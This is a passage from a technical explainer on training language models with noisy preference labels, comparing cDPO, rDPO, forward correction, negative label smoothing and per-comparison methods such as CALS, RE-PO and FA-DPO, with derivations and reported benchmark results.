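cDPO adds a share of the reversed loss L′, whereas rDPO subtracts one. A flip swaps L and L′. Averaging the formula over flipped and unflipped labels therefore gives two terms in the reversed loss, −ε(1 − ε) and +ε(1 − ε), which cancel. The loss on the correct label keeps a coefficient of [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1. On average, the trainer minimises the loss that unflipped labels would have given.

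The rDPO loss is also a smoothed loss. Smoothing gives the recorded choice a weight of 1 − α and the opposite choice a weight of α, and these are exactly the two rDPO weights if

α = −ε / (1 − 2ε).

A flip rate of 0.1 gives α = −0.125, with targets of 1.125 and −0.125. A flip rate of 0.4 gives α = −2, with targets of 3 and −2. No predicted probability can reach these targets, but their average can still be between 0 and 1. With q = 0.9 and a flip rate of ε = 0.2, annotators record the first response as the winner 74% of the time, and the average target is 0.74 × 1.333 − 0.26 × 0.333 = 0.9 (own calculation).

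The third method leaves the label alone and changes the prediction. If the model gives the first response a probability p of being preferred, the probability that the record favours it is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

The trainer then applies the logistic loss to p′ instead of p. Researchers who study noisy labels call this forward correction and the rDPO approach backward correction.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used forward correction, assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers are right by luck, so ε = 0.05. The paper's reason was that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when the difference in reward is extreme. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 10 leaves a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that the worse response wins, so one misclick on such a pair looks like strong evidence against the model. Early experiments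 suggested that the adjustment helped, but none of the paper's six ablations removes it, so its separate effect is unknown.

The table compares the methods for a pair with q = 0.9 and ε = 0.2 when the model predicts p = 0.6. The noise-free factor is −0.30 (own calculation).

| Method | Factor if the record favours the first response | Factor if it favours the second | Average factor | Where p settles |
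|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO, α = 0.2 | −0.20 | +0.40 | −0.04 | 0.64 |
| Hard labels | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.14 | 0.74 |
| rDPO, α = −0.33 | −0.73 | +0.93 | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| Forward correction | −0.26 | +0.33 | −0.11 | 0.90 |

### How strongly each label pulls

With a hard label, training raises the recorded winner's margin with strength 1 − p, where p is now the predicted probability that the recorded winner is preferred. Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO subtracts ε from this strength and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to it. At ε = 0.4 and p = ½, the strengths are 0.1 for cDPO, 0.5 for DPO and 2.5 for rDPO.

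rDPO updates move faster in the right direction when the label is correct, and faster in the wrong direction when an annotator has flipped it. Most labels are correct, so the average update moves faster in the right direction.

Faster training alone is a weak argument for rDPO, since raising the learning rate could also provide it. At the start of DPO training, the DPO, cDPO and rDPO gradients differ only in length, and their noise scales with that length. At ε = 0.4, cDPO multiplies the label variance by 0.04 and rDPO multiplies it by 25, but the ratio of the average gradient to its standard deviation is the same for both.

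The methods diverge once predictions move away from one half. Multiplying the rDPO gradient by 1 − 2ε, to bring it back to the usual length, gives

(p − z)∇h − 2ε(p − ½)∇h,

where z is the recorded label. The first term is the ordinary hard-label gradient. The second pushes the prediction away from one half, which offsets the pull towards one half that flips cause on average (own calculation). In cDPO, the corresponding term has the opposite sign and adds to that pull.

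### A biased loss with the right minimum

Chowdhury and colleagues object to forward correction because its loss is biased, meaning that its average over flips differs from the loss on clean labels. For example, if annotators are unanimous, 20% of records are flipped and the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.9, the clean loss is 0.11 and the average forward-corrected loss is 0.51 (own calculation).

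But the bias does not move the minimum. The average logistic loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label's frequency. Here the prediction is p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and the recorded label favours the first response with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)q. These are equal exactly when p = q. Lukasik and colleagues likewise note that forward correction gives a biased estimate of the loss, but the best classifier still minimises it.

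The gradients of the two corrections are closely related. For any single label, the forward-corrected gradient equals the rDPO gradient multiplied by

(1 − 2ε)²p(1 − p) / [p′(1 − p′)].

When some labels are flipped, this multiplier is always positive and below 1, and it does not depend on which response won. At ε = 0.2, it is 0.36 for a prediction of 0.5, 0.17 for 0.9 and 0.02 for 0.99 (own calculation). Forward correction therefore moves each pair in the same average direction as rDPO, but it puts less weight on a pair the more confident the model already is.

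Forward correction limits the damage from a flipped label on an easy pair. Suppose the model is nearly certain that the first response is better, but the label favours the second. The gradient with respect to the reward difference then has a magnitude near 1 with a hard label and near 1 + ε/(1 − 2ε) with rDPO. With forward correction it is close to 0, because the loss accounts for the label as a probable mistake. That loss never exceeds −log ε, which is 1.61 at ε = 0.2.

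The drawback is that a confidently wrong model gets equally little correction. DPO doesn't start out confidently wrong, because it initially gives every prediction a probability of one half, but a reward model trained further from an earlier version could.

### Which sign gives the smallest gradient error?

rDPO removes the bias and cDPO reduces the variance. We can extend the squared-error formula for a batch to find the best compromise. Suppose that B comparisons have the same q and the same ∇h, of length 1. Let d = q − ½ be the distance of the true preference probability from an even split, and let m = (1 − 2ε)d be what remains of it after flips. The squared error of the batch gradient is

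[(1 − 2α)m − d]² + (1 − 2α)²(¼ − m²)/B.

The first term is squared bias and the second is variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − 2α = md / [m² + (¼ − m²)/B].

The table shows the best smoothing level for a flip rate of 0.2 (own calculation).

| True probability q | B = 1 | B = 16 | B = 64 | B = 256 | Unlimited B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.10 | −0.16 | −0.33 |
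| 0.75 | 0.43 | −0.01 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | −0.19 | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

For a single comparison, the best smoothing level is always positive, and flips raise it. It equals ε + (1 − 2ε) × 2q(1 − q), the probability that a careful annotator would disagree with the recorded label. If annotators are unanimous, this is ε, so cDPO is best. With unlimited data, the best level is the rDPO level, whatever q is.

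The more contested the preference, the more comparisons it takes for the sign to change, from about 3 when q = 1 to 5 when q = 0.9, 15 when q = 0.75 and 103 when q = 0.6. Contested pairs need more data because the remaining lead m is small, so dividing by 1 − 2ε mostly magnifies noise.

The full rDPO correction can also be worse than no correction. This table gives the squared error at q = 0.9 and ε = 0.2 (own calculation):

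| Method | B = 1 | B = 16 | B = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO, α = 0.2 | 0.135 | 0.070 | 0.066 |
| Hard labels | 0.218 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| rDPO, α = −0.33 | 0.534 | 0.033 | 0.002 |

With one comparison, rDPO has four times the error of cDPO. With 256, its error is about a thirtieth of cDPO's.

Real gradients only partly share a direction, so we again replace B with M = 1 + (B − 1)c, where c is the average cosine. In a batch of 256 with c = 0.01, M is 3.6 and the best smoothing level at q = 0.9 is +0.07. With c = 0.1, M is 26.5 and the best level is −0.24 (own calculation). Because we are uncertain how well gradients align in preference training, we are also uncertain which sign is best for a single step.

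Over a whole run, small steps average out label noise much as a larger batch does. In the earlier example, steps with ηL = 0.01 had the same effect as a batch of 100 with a shared direction. The best smoothing level for such a batch at q = 0.9 is −0.31 (own calculation). The squared-error argument for negative smoothing is therefore stronger for the end point of training than for any single step.

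### A loss with no lower limit

This argument assumes that the model averages over similar comparisons. If the model can instead fit each label separately, a negative α lets it reduce the loss without limit. The smoothed loss is −log σ(h) + αh, where h is the recorded winner's margin, and the second term keeps falling as h grows. At ε = 0.2, the loss is about −10 at a margin of 30 and about −100 at a margin of 300.

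Training on hard labels also keeps increasing the margins, but the gradient on each margin shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. Under rDPO, the gradient never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε) in magnitude, which is a third at ε = 0.2. A model with enough capacity can therefore keep lowering its rDPO loss indefinitely by enlarging the margins of all recorded winners, including the wrong ones.

Pooling a few similar comparisons does not fully prevent this. Suppose everyone prefers the first response, the flip rate is 0.2 and the dataset contains ten such comparisons. There is a 38% chance that annotators flip at most one of them, in which case the average rDPO target is above 1 and the loss again has no minimum (own calculation). Forward correction also pushes the margin upwards in this case, but its loss cannot fall below −log(1 − ε) and its gradient approaches zero.

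Overestimating the flip rate has a similar effect. If the true rate is 0.1 and the trainer assumes 0.2, the average target exceeds 1 for every pair on which more than 87.5% of careful annotators agree (own calculation), and more data does not correct this error.

Wei and colleagues observed such runaway losses in a two-class task from the UCI collection of small public datasets. The average loss was 0.18 with clean, hard labels and 0.20 when they flipped 10% of the labels and used the matching level of α = −0.125. It fell to −28 with the level suited to 20% flips, and to below −61,000 with the level suited to 30%.

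They also bound the gap between average loss on the training sample and average loss on new data. With negative smoothing, the bound is 1 − 2α times as large as with hard labels, which makes it five times as large at the rDPO level for ε = 0.4. Positive smoothing shrinks only part of the bound. In their image classifiers, negative smoothing from the start of training often led to poor solutions. Training on hard labels first and then switching to negative smoothing worked much better. They explain that networks learn easy and correctly labelled examples first, so negative smoothing applied later strengthens patterns that are mostly right.

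### What flips cost in extra data

The theory of rDPO concerns how close the trained policy gets to the best one. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the flip rate is known, that the parameters are bounded and that the starting policy produces varied enough responses. The bound on parameters rules out the infinite margins just described. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from normalisation, they prove that the error in the parameters is at most of the order

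[1 / (1 − 2ε)] × √(k/n),

where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of comparisons. The shortfall in reward has a similar bound when the sampled comparisons cover all feature directions. To reach the same guarantee as DPO on clean labels, rDPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2, 6.25 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4. For general neural networks, their bound includes a term that does not vanish with more data.

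The multiplier compares two upper bounds, so the actual cost may be different. We can work it out exactly for the simplest task, estimating q for one kind of pair from many independent labels. Relative to clean labels, the number needed for the same accuracy rises by a factor of

1 + ε(1 − ε) / [(1 − 2ε)²q(1 − q)].

At q = ½ this equals 1/(1 − 2ε)². At q = 0.9 and ε = 0.2 it is 5.9, about twice the multiplier from the bound (own calculation). Clean labels on a clear-cut pair vary so little that flips account for most of the noise.

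Forward correction has the same drawback in this task. If a share s of the records favours the first response, both corrections estimate q as (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε), provided the result lies between 0 and 1. They can give different estimates when the model must fit many kinds of pairs with shared parameters. In that case, forward correction is the maximum-likelihood method, so according to standard statistical theory it makes the most efficient use of a large sample if the model and the flip rate are right.

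Chowdhury and colleagues also show that the variance of the rDPO loss, before dividing by 1 − 2ε, stays bounded as ε approaches one half. Leaving out the division does not change where the minimum is, but it shrinks the informative part of the gradient as well as the variance, so more data is still needed.

### Tests on language models

The clearest test of rDPO used film reviews from IMDb. The task was to continue the first 20 tokens of a review in a positive tone. Chowdhury and colleagues generated four continuations per opening with GPT-2 Large and scored them with a sentiment classifier. They kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which gave 10,000 training comparisons. The label always favored the higher-scoring continuation, so the data had no disagreement noise and q was effectively 1. They then flipped 40% of the labels.

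The table gives the mean score of newly generated reviews, where the highest possible score is 1.

| Training steps | DPO on clean labels | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

rDPO did as well with 40% flips as DPO did with none. Two other preference losses, IPO (which uses squared error) and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss), scored 0.82 and 0.90 after 1,000 steps on the flipped data.

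The poor cDPO result fits the theory. With α = 0.4 and 40% flips, the average target for the better response is only 0.52, and the matching margin is 0.08. Hard labels give an average target of 0.60 and a margin of 0.41 (own calculation). In DPO, the margin measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so cDPO can reach its target with little change to the policy.

The exact gap between DPO and cDPO is less certain. DPO's score varied between 0.72 and 0.93 across checkpoints. The published standard deviations at the last step, 0.32 for DPO and 0.37 for cDPO, measure the spread across individual reviews, not across repeated runs. They are roughly what would result if 12% of DPO's reviews and 17% of cDPO's scored near 0 and the rest near 1 (own calculation).

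This set-up suits negative smoothing in several ways. The trainer knew the flip rate, the flips were independent of the content, and every comparison tested the same single quality, sentiment. At a batch size of 16, 1,000 steps make 1.6 passes through the data, so the model has little chance to memorise individual labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test with a separate reward model, followed by reinforcement learning with PPO. The mean score was 0.94 with the rDPO loss, 0.87 with positive smoothing and 0.78 with hard labels. On clean labels it was 0.99. Positive smoothing beat hard labels here, although it lost to them in DPO, possibly because PPO can still improve a policy when the rewards are compressed, as long as they rank the responses correctly, whereas in DPO a small margin means a small change in the policy. The experiments did not test this explanation. They also did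 not include forward correction, even though Chowdhury and colleagues write out its loss before deriving their own.

A second experiment used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues without adding flips. The true flip rate was unknown, so the team tried rDPO with values from 0.1 to 0.4, chose 0.1 because it best predicted held-out labels, and then used the same value for cDPO. A language model compared each policy's answers with the responses annotators had chosen. The table gives the improvement in win rate over the starting policy.

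| Method | GPT-2 Large, judged by Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO, α = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO, α = −0.125 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The methods rank in the same order as in the IMDb test with DPO, with both models and both judges. But the comparison favours rDPO, because the team chose ε based on rDPO's results and did not tune cDPO separately. The lead of rDPO over DPO is 2.1 points with the smaller model and 5.4 with the larger, and the paper does not report the spread between runs for either.

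These results do not show that 10% of the labels were flipped. Negative smoothing enlarges the policy's target margins, which could help if ordinary DPO had left the policy too close to its starting point. Lowering β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, can also make the policy change more. Comparing rDPO with DPO at several values of β would help to distinguish between the two explanations, flipped labels and too small a change in the policy.

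### Why positive smoothing still helps image classifiers

Positive smoothing has done better in research on images. In a noisy-label test by Lukasik and colleagues, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In that test, 20% of the labels were random, which would be a flip rate of 0.1 in a two-class problem because half of the random labels would be right. On ImageNet, the best accuracy was 70.9% with hard labels, 71.6% with smoothing and 73.4% with forward correction.

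They put the improvement down to regularisation, meaning a restraint on how closely the model fits its training data. They relate smoothing to a penalty on large weights. Their measurements on CIFAR-100 support this account. They checked how networks classified the training images that had received wrong labels:

| Smoothing setting | Predicted the true class | Predicted the wrong recorded class |
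|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.1 | 48.6% | 12.3% |
| 0.2 | 53.0% | 8.3% |

Smoothing more than halved the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images also rose, from 86.8% to 88.3%. Calculating the average gradient cannot capture this benefit, because the calculation takes the model's predictions as given and leaves out how the network comes to memorise its labels.

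Backward correction, the counterpart of rDPO, did worse than hard labels on the CIFAR datasets at low settings and better at high ones. Contrary to theory, all the methods tested worked best at settings well above the true noise rate. Loss correction at high settings reached the highest accuracy.

The corrections did not recover the right probabilities in practice. On CIFAR-100, at the theoretically correct setting of 0.2, the calibration error was 0.266 with backward correction and 0.165 with forward correction, compared with 0.111 for hard labels. The guarantee that p settles at q holds for a model that averages over flips. These networks were trained on each image many times with the same label, and the corrections made them more confident in both wrong and right labels.

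Wei and colleagues tried both signs on CIFAR-10 at several noise levels. The table gives test accuracy with the best positive and best negative setting in each row.

| Wrong labels | Hard labels | Best positive smoothing | Best negative smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.44% | 93.05% | 93.55% |
| 20% | 85.08% | 88.88% | 88.94% |
| 40% | 80.42% | 82.11% | 84.52% |
| 60% | 75.34% | 74.21% | 77.42% |

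Positive and negative smoothing did about equally well with 20% wrong labels, and negative smoothing did better at 40% and 60%. But negative smoothing also did slightly better on clean labels, where there were no flips to correct, so part of its advantage must come from something else. For both signs, training could start from scratch or from a network already trained on hard labels, and the table reports the better result.

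On small UCI datasets, the best sign changed more clearly. On Splice, a DNA-sequence task, α = 0.4 was most accurate with clean labels, at 98.0%, while α = −4 reached 94.3%. With 40% of labels flipped, α = −4 was best at 84.5%. Hard labels reached 80.6%, and positive smoothing did worse than that. On Heart, negative smoothing raised accuracy from 77.1% to 85.3% at the same flip rate. All the Heart scores are multiples of 1/61, so the test set probably had 61 patients, which would make the gain five more patients classified correctly (own calculation).

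For symmetric flips in two classes, Wei and colleagues derive a formula that allows for both signs. If α₀ would be the best level on clean labels, the best level on flipped labels is

α = (α₀ − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Flipped labels already act like smoothing, so the trainer should add only enough to reach α₀, the level that would be best with clean labels. If α₀ is 0.1 and the flip rate is 0.05, the trainer should smooth at 0.056. At a flip rate of 0.1, hard labels are best, and at 0.2 the level should be −0.17. Setting α₀ = 0 gives the rDPO level (own calculation). Under the formula, regularisation can justify positive smoothing at low flip rates, but the sign should change as flips become more common. The formula does not determine α₀, which depends on the model and the amount of data.

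Wei and colleagues also state that forward correction is a special case of negative smoothing under symmetric flips. This holds at the optimum of a fully flexible model, but the two losses differ elsewhere, and so do the training results. On CIFAR-10, negative smoothing reached 89.1% accuracy with 20% wrong labels and 77.8% with 60%, compared with 84.9% and 74.0% for forward correction. At 40% they were nearly equal. Early-learning regularisation, another method in the comparison, beat both at every noise level, with 88.9% accuracy at 60% wrong labels.

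### When flips need no correction

A trainer who only wants to rank responses may not need any correction. Random flips move preference probabilities towards one half without reversing the preferences, and Im and Li prove that ordinary DPO can tolerate flip rates close to one half if the data are favourable. Their theorem, which also covers IPO and SLiC, describes a model after a limited number of training steps. This matches how developers train language models more closely than a theory of the final minimum does.

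In their set-up, every comparison is between the same two answers, and a prompt belongs to one of two groups with opposite correct preferences. The model represents prompts as points on a sphere, clustered around one direction for each group. A number γ measures how tightly the points cluster relative to the dimension D of the sphere's space. With N comparisons and sufficiently separated groups, the share of new prompts on which the model picks the wrong answer is at most a constant times

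exp(−Dγ² / [5(2 + γ)]),

as long as ε is below one half by a margin of order [(2 + γ)/γ] × √(log N / N).

The bound does not grow with ε within this range. For D = 512, the exponential is about 10⁻⁴⁴ at γ = 2 but 0.47 at γ = 1/8, where it guarantees almost nothing (own calculation). When the groups are less distinct, the number of comparisons needed to remain robust grows at least as fast as 1/[γ²(1 − 2ε)²], up to logarithmic factors. This dependence on the flip rate matches the rDPO bound, even though this theorem applies no correction. The flips themselves therefore create the need for extra data, and choosing hard labels over negative smoothing would not remove it.

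Im and Li tested the prediction with Llama 3.1 8B on Anthropic's evaluation datasets, which contain statements generated with a language model to probe such models' attitudes. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels and averaged ten runs at each rate. Prompts about willingness to make acausal trades had well-separated representations, with a distance of 18.3 between the group averages, and accuracy held steady up to fairly high flip rates. Prompts about removing safety precautions had a distance of only 5.1, and accuracy began to decline steadily at much lower flip rates. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets of prompts better and was more robust, while a smaller 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both counts.

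They suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-aware method when it is low. They leave noise-robust losses to future work, so a trainer can't tell from their theorem whether rDPO would be a good choice in that case. The batch calculation gives a reason for caution. When separation is poor, few comparisons clearly support the same distinction, and with so few, the variance that negative smoothing adds can outweigh the bias it removes.

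## Can the smoothing level be set separately for each comparison?

A trainer can give each comparison its own smoothing level, but this requires an estimate of how uncertain each label is. In theory, the best level depends on the true preference probability q, which differs from pair to pair. The rule min(q, 1 − q) from Theorem 3.1 gives α = 0.05 for a pair with q = 0.95 and α = 0.4 for a pair with q = 0.6. Most datasets record one choice per pair, so the trainer doesn't know q. Several methods instead estimate the uncertainty from a model's predictions. They usually beat fixed smoothing in their inventors' tests, but they can discount correct labels that the model has not learned yet.

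### Counting how often labels contradict the model

Huang and colleagues developed Confidence Aware Label Smoothing (CALS) to vary the smoothing level across comparisons. A disagreement rate can't be estimated from a single label, so CALS groups all pairs on which the model is about equally confident. It then sets each group's smoothing level to the fraction of labels in that group that contradict the model's prediction.

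For each batch, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. It computes p, the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner.
2. It puts the comparison into one of K bins, according to the distance between p and one half. With K = 10, predictions of 0.70 to 0.75 share a bin with predictions of 0.25 to 0.30, because swapping the two responses turns one range into the other.
3. It takes a gradient step on the smoothed loss, using the current α of each comparison's bin.
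4. It updates each bin's α with the new counts.

The update rule for bin k is

α_k = (α₀N_k + C_k) / (N_k + n_k).

Here n_k is the number of comparisons in the bin so far, and C_k is the number of those in which the model gave the recorded loser the higher score. The prior α₀ is the starting level, and N_k is the number of comparisons the prior counts for.

Suppose α₀ = 0.1 and N_k = 100, and the bin for 0.70 to 0.75 contains 300 comparisons, 90 of which contradicted the model. The new smoothing level is (10 + 90) / (100 + 300) = 0.25. Training raises the recorded winner's margin with strength 1 − p − α, where p is the probability the model gave that winner. If p is 0.72, the strength is 0.03, compared with 0.28 for a hard label. If p is 0.28, the strength is 0.47 instead of 0.72 (own calculation). Ordinary training already computes these probabilities, so CALS adds almost no computation.

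A smoothing level above one half would reverse the label, so the published definition sets any level of one half or more to zero. If the model is wrong more often than right at some confidence level, training at that confidence level reverts to hard labels, which makes sense because the model needs correcting. The algorithm's update rule omits the step that sets the smoothing level to zero.

Counting labels also prevents a collapse that would occur if α were set from the model's own uncertainty. If a trainer skipped the bins and set α = 1 − p whenever the model favoured the first response with probability p, the average gradient factor, p − q − α(1 − 2q), would equal 2(1 − q)(p − ½). This is positive for every p above one half unless annotators unanimously prefer the first response (q = 1), so training would pull all other margins back to zero (own calculation).

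### Where CALS settles

For smoothing levels that depend on the prediction, training settles where p = q + α(1 − 2q), as it does for fixed levels. Suppose that annotators make no mistakes, most of them prefer the first response, and the model has learned to favour it. The labels then contradict the model with probability 1 − q, so α = 1 − q and

p = q + (1 − q)(1 − 2q) = q² + (1 − q)².

The resting point is the probability that two careful annotators agree about the pair. For q = 0.75, this is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. In this ideal case, CALS reaches the same result as a trainer who knew q and set the smoothing level to min(q, 1 − q).

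The formula is simpler when written in terms of reward margins. If the true margin is h, the learned margin has size ln cosh h, where cosh h is the average of e^h and e^(−h). The table compares this with fixed smoothing (own calculation).

| True margin | Learned margin, CALS | Share kept, CALS | Share kept, fixed α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 24% | 79% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 43% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 66% | 71% |
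| 4 | 3.31 | 83% | 51% |
| 8 | 7.31 | 91% | 27% |

Unlike fixed smoothing, which mainly compresses large margins, CALS mainly compresses small ones. It reduces any margin by at most ln 2 (about 0.69), so a far better response keeps most of its advantage, but a slightly better response loses most of it.

The derivation assumes that pairs with the same prediction also have the same q. If the model gives unanimous and contested pairs the same prediction, they share a bin and get the same α. A fixed level has this problem across the whole dataset.

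CALS also treats mistaken labels as ordinary uncertainty. With q = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, training settles at 0.74 with hard labels and at 0.74² + 0.26² ≈ 0.62 with CALS (own calculation). Like any positive smoothing, CALS adds to the average effect of flips.

### Does CALS produce better language models?

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Zephyr-7B and StarChat2-15B, on UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons labelled by a language model, and Orca, an instruction-tuning dataset. The baseline was DPO with a fixed smoothing level, which also served as the prior α₀ for CALS. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to held-out prompts, and a reward model, ArmoRM, scored the same answers separately.

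CALS had the higher win rate at both model sizes. The paper doesn't describe repeated training runs, so the gain could partly reflect chance. ArmoRM is also a favourable judge, because the team used its UltraFeedback overall-quality score, which predicts the kind of ratings that produced the training labels.

In a second test on Zephyr-7B, the team set the baseline's smoothing parameter to 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The method only allows smoothing levels below one half, so these values appear to be weights on the recorded label, which would correspond to α = 0.2, 0.1 and 0. CALS beat the baseline at all three settings, and its performance hardly depended on the prior.

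The test does not separate the effect of varying the level from the effect of smoothing more. If labels contradict the model on 30% of pairs, the average CALS level approaches 0.3, which is higher than any of the three fixed levels. A baseline fixed at the average CALS level would show whether varying the level helps.

The contradiction rate is also harder to interpret when training runs for several passes. On the first pass, the model predicts each choice before training on that label, so contradictions reflect real uncertainty. By the second pass, the model may have memorised the label, so the contradiction rate can fall even though the label is no more reliable. The team trained Zephyr for one pass and StarChat2 for two.

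### Using other reward models to judge labels

A trainer can also get confidence estimates from separate models. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged the ten reward margins in favour of the recorded winner and called the result preference strength. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, about 25% of the training pairs had a negative average, even though the models had trained on those labels.

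The logistic function turns this average margin into a soft label. An average of 2 gives the recorded winner a target of 0.88, and an average of −2 gives it 0.12 (own calculation). A negative average therefore reverses the label, which CALS never does. The approach assumes that the ensemble's average margin reflects the true preference.

To test that assumption, the team asked GPT-4 to relabel the validation set and sorted the pairs by preference strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group closest to zero, and 16.4% in the lowest group. If GPT-4's labels are correct, reversing the original labels in the lowest group would correct about five for every one it made wrong.

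Another experiment is less convincing than it looks. Wang and colleagues trained new reward models on the 20% of training pairs with the lowest preference strength. These models did worse than chance on the validation set, but models trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed did about as well as models trained on normal data. The team concluded that the original labels were wrong. But they had chosen these pairs because the ensemble disagreed with the labels, so reversing the labels made them match the ensemble. The new models could have done well by learning to match the ensemble's preferences, whether or not each reversed label was correct.

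The team then used its reward models to train Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting models with one trained on an ordinary reward model, using 100 prompts for each task:

| Task | Ensemble soft labels: wins, ties, losses | Reversing the weakest labels: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 69, 24, 7 | 66, 24, 10 |
| Helpful answers | 24, 60, 16 | 20, 60, 20 |
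| Summaries, familiar type | 64, 8, 28 | 53, 5, 42 |
| Summaries, new type | 61, 5, 34 | 53, 12, 35 |

Soft labels helped a lot with harmful prompts but little with helpful answers. Just reversing the labels with the lowest preference strength improved harmlessness almost as much, so most of that gain probably came from a small set of suspicious labels rather than from fine distinctions in confidence. The method also requires training ten extra reward models, which the team lists as a limitation.

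*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) needs only one reward model. After each pass through the data, it moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction, and the next pass uses the updated labels. The aim is to prevent overfitting. The method assumes that the model learns well-supported preferences before their labels weaken much. If the model still predicts one half for some pair and each pass moves the label 30% of the way, a label of 1 falls to 0.58 after five passes (own calculation). This helps if the label was wrong, but it also weakens a correct label on an unusual pair.

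### Estimating which labels are mistakes

Unlike CALS and the ensemble, two other methods distinguish careful disagreement from mistakes by estimating a flip rate that depends on the annotator or the pair.

*RE-PO* estimates how reliable each annotator is. Let η be the probability that an annotator's recorded label is correct, and let p be the model's probability for the recorded winner. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this particular label is correct is

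w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

RE-PO uses w as the training target for the recorded winner. It then sets each annotator's reliability to the average w over that annotator's labels, and repeats both steps. In practice, it updates reliability gradually after each batch.

At the start of DPO training, p is one half and w equals η, so training begins with ordinary label smoothing at α = 1 − η. If η = 0.9 and the model later gives the recorded winner a probability of only 0.05, w falls to 0.32. This target is still above the prediction of 0.05, so the step raises the recorded winner's margin, although the paper describes such a low target as reversing the direction of training. The step raises the margin whenever η is above one half, which means the annotator is estimated to be better than chance. For DPO, the gradient is exactly that of forward correction with ε = 1 − η (own calculation). Under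 that condition on η, RE-PO can therefore reduce the effect of a suspicious label almost to nothing but cannot reverse it.

The RE-PO paper proves that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model already predicts the true preferences and does not predict one half for every pair. In tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, adding RE-PO to DPO and three other preference losses generally improved results on AlpacaEval 2, by at most 7.0 percentage points. The paper also reports gains on MultiPref, where real annotators judged the same pairs.

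In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. They argue that annotators make more mistakes on some content, such as long responses. Their method, FA-DPO, uses logistic regression to predict the probability of a flip from response length, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the model's own reward margin. FA-DPO then applies forward correction with that probability and alternates between updating the flip model and the language model.

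If the estimated flip rate exceeds one half, the gradient changes sign and FA-DPO trains on the opposite label. One theorem in the FA-DPO paper shows that the corrected loss has the same minimiser as the loss on clean labels, provided the flip rates are accurate. A second theorem shows that the flip model converges quickly if the preference predictions are accurate.

Each guarantee assumes that the trainer already knows part of what has to be estimated. The data alone may not determine the rest, because real disagreement and mistakes can produce the same records. Telling them apart then depends on restrictions placed on the two models. FA-DPO, for instance, could treat a real preference for shorter answers as a recording error that depends on length.

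The experiments used language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for the smallest, Pythia-1B. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the model ranks correctly. Win rate compares the trained model with the model before preference training and counts a tie as half a win.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
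|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| HH Golden | 0% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 87.0% | 88.7% |
| HH Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 78.6% |

FA-DPO lost almost no accuracy when 40% of the labels were wrong, but this result depends on how the team created the errors. They used a logistic model of the same general kind as FA-DPO's flip model to assign each pair a flip probability, and flipped the label whenever that probability exceeded 0.8. The flips were therefore a fixed function of the pair's features. The team deliberately limited FA-DPO's flip model to length in these tests, yet its estimates still had a correlation of 0.935 with the true flip probabilities. A model that has learned which pairs were flipped can reverse their labels and lose very little information.

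Human mistakes are unlikely to be so predictable. The rows without added flips are closer to ordinary use. In those rows, FA-DPO improved accuracy on UltraFeedback but had practically the same win rate as DPO.

### Allowing for errors in the confidence estimate

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the possibility that the confidence estimate is wrong. Their method, DPO-PRO, requires a soft score s for each pair, such as a share of votes or a probability from a reward model. It then trains against the least favourable preference probability t within a set distance of s:

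(t − s)² ≤ ρs(1 − s).

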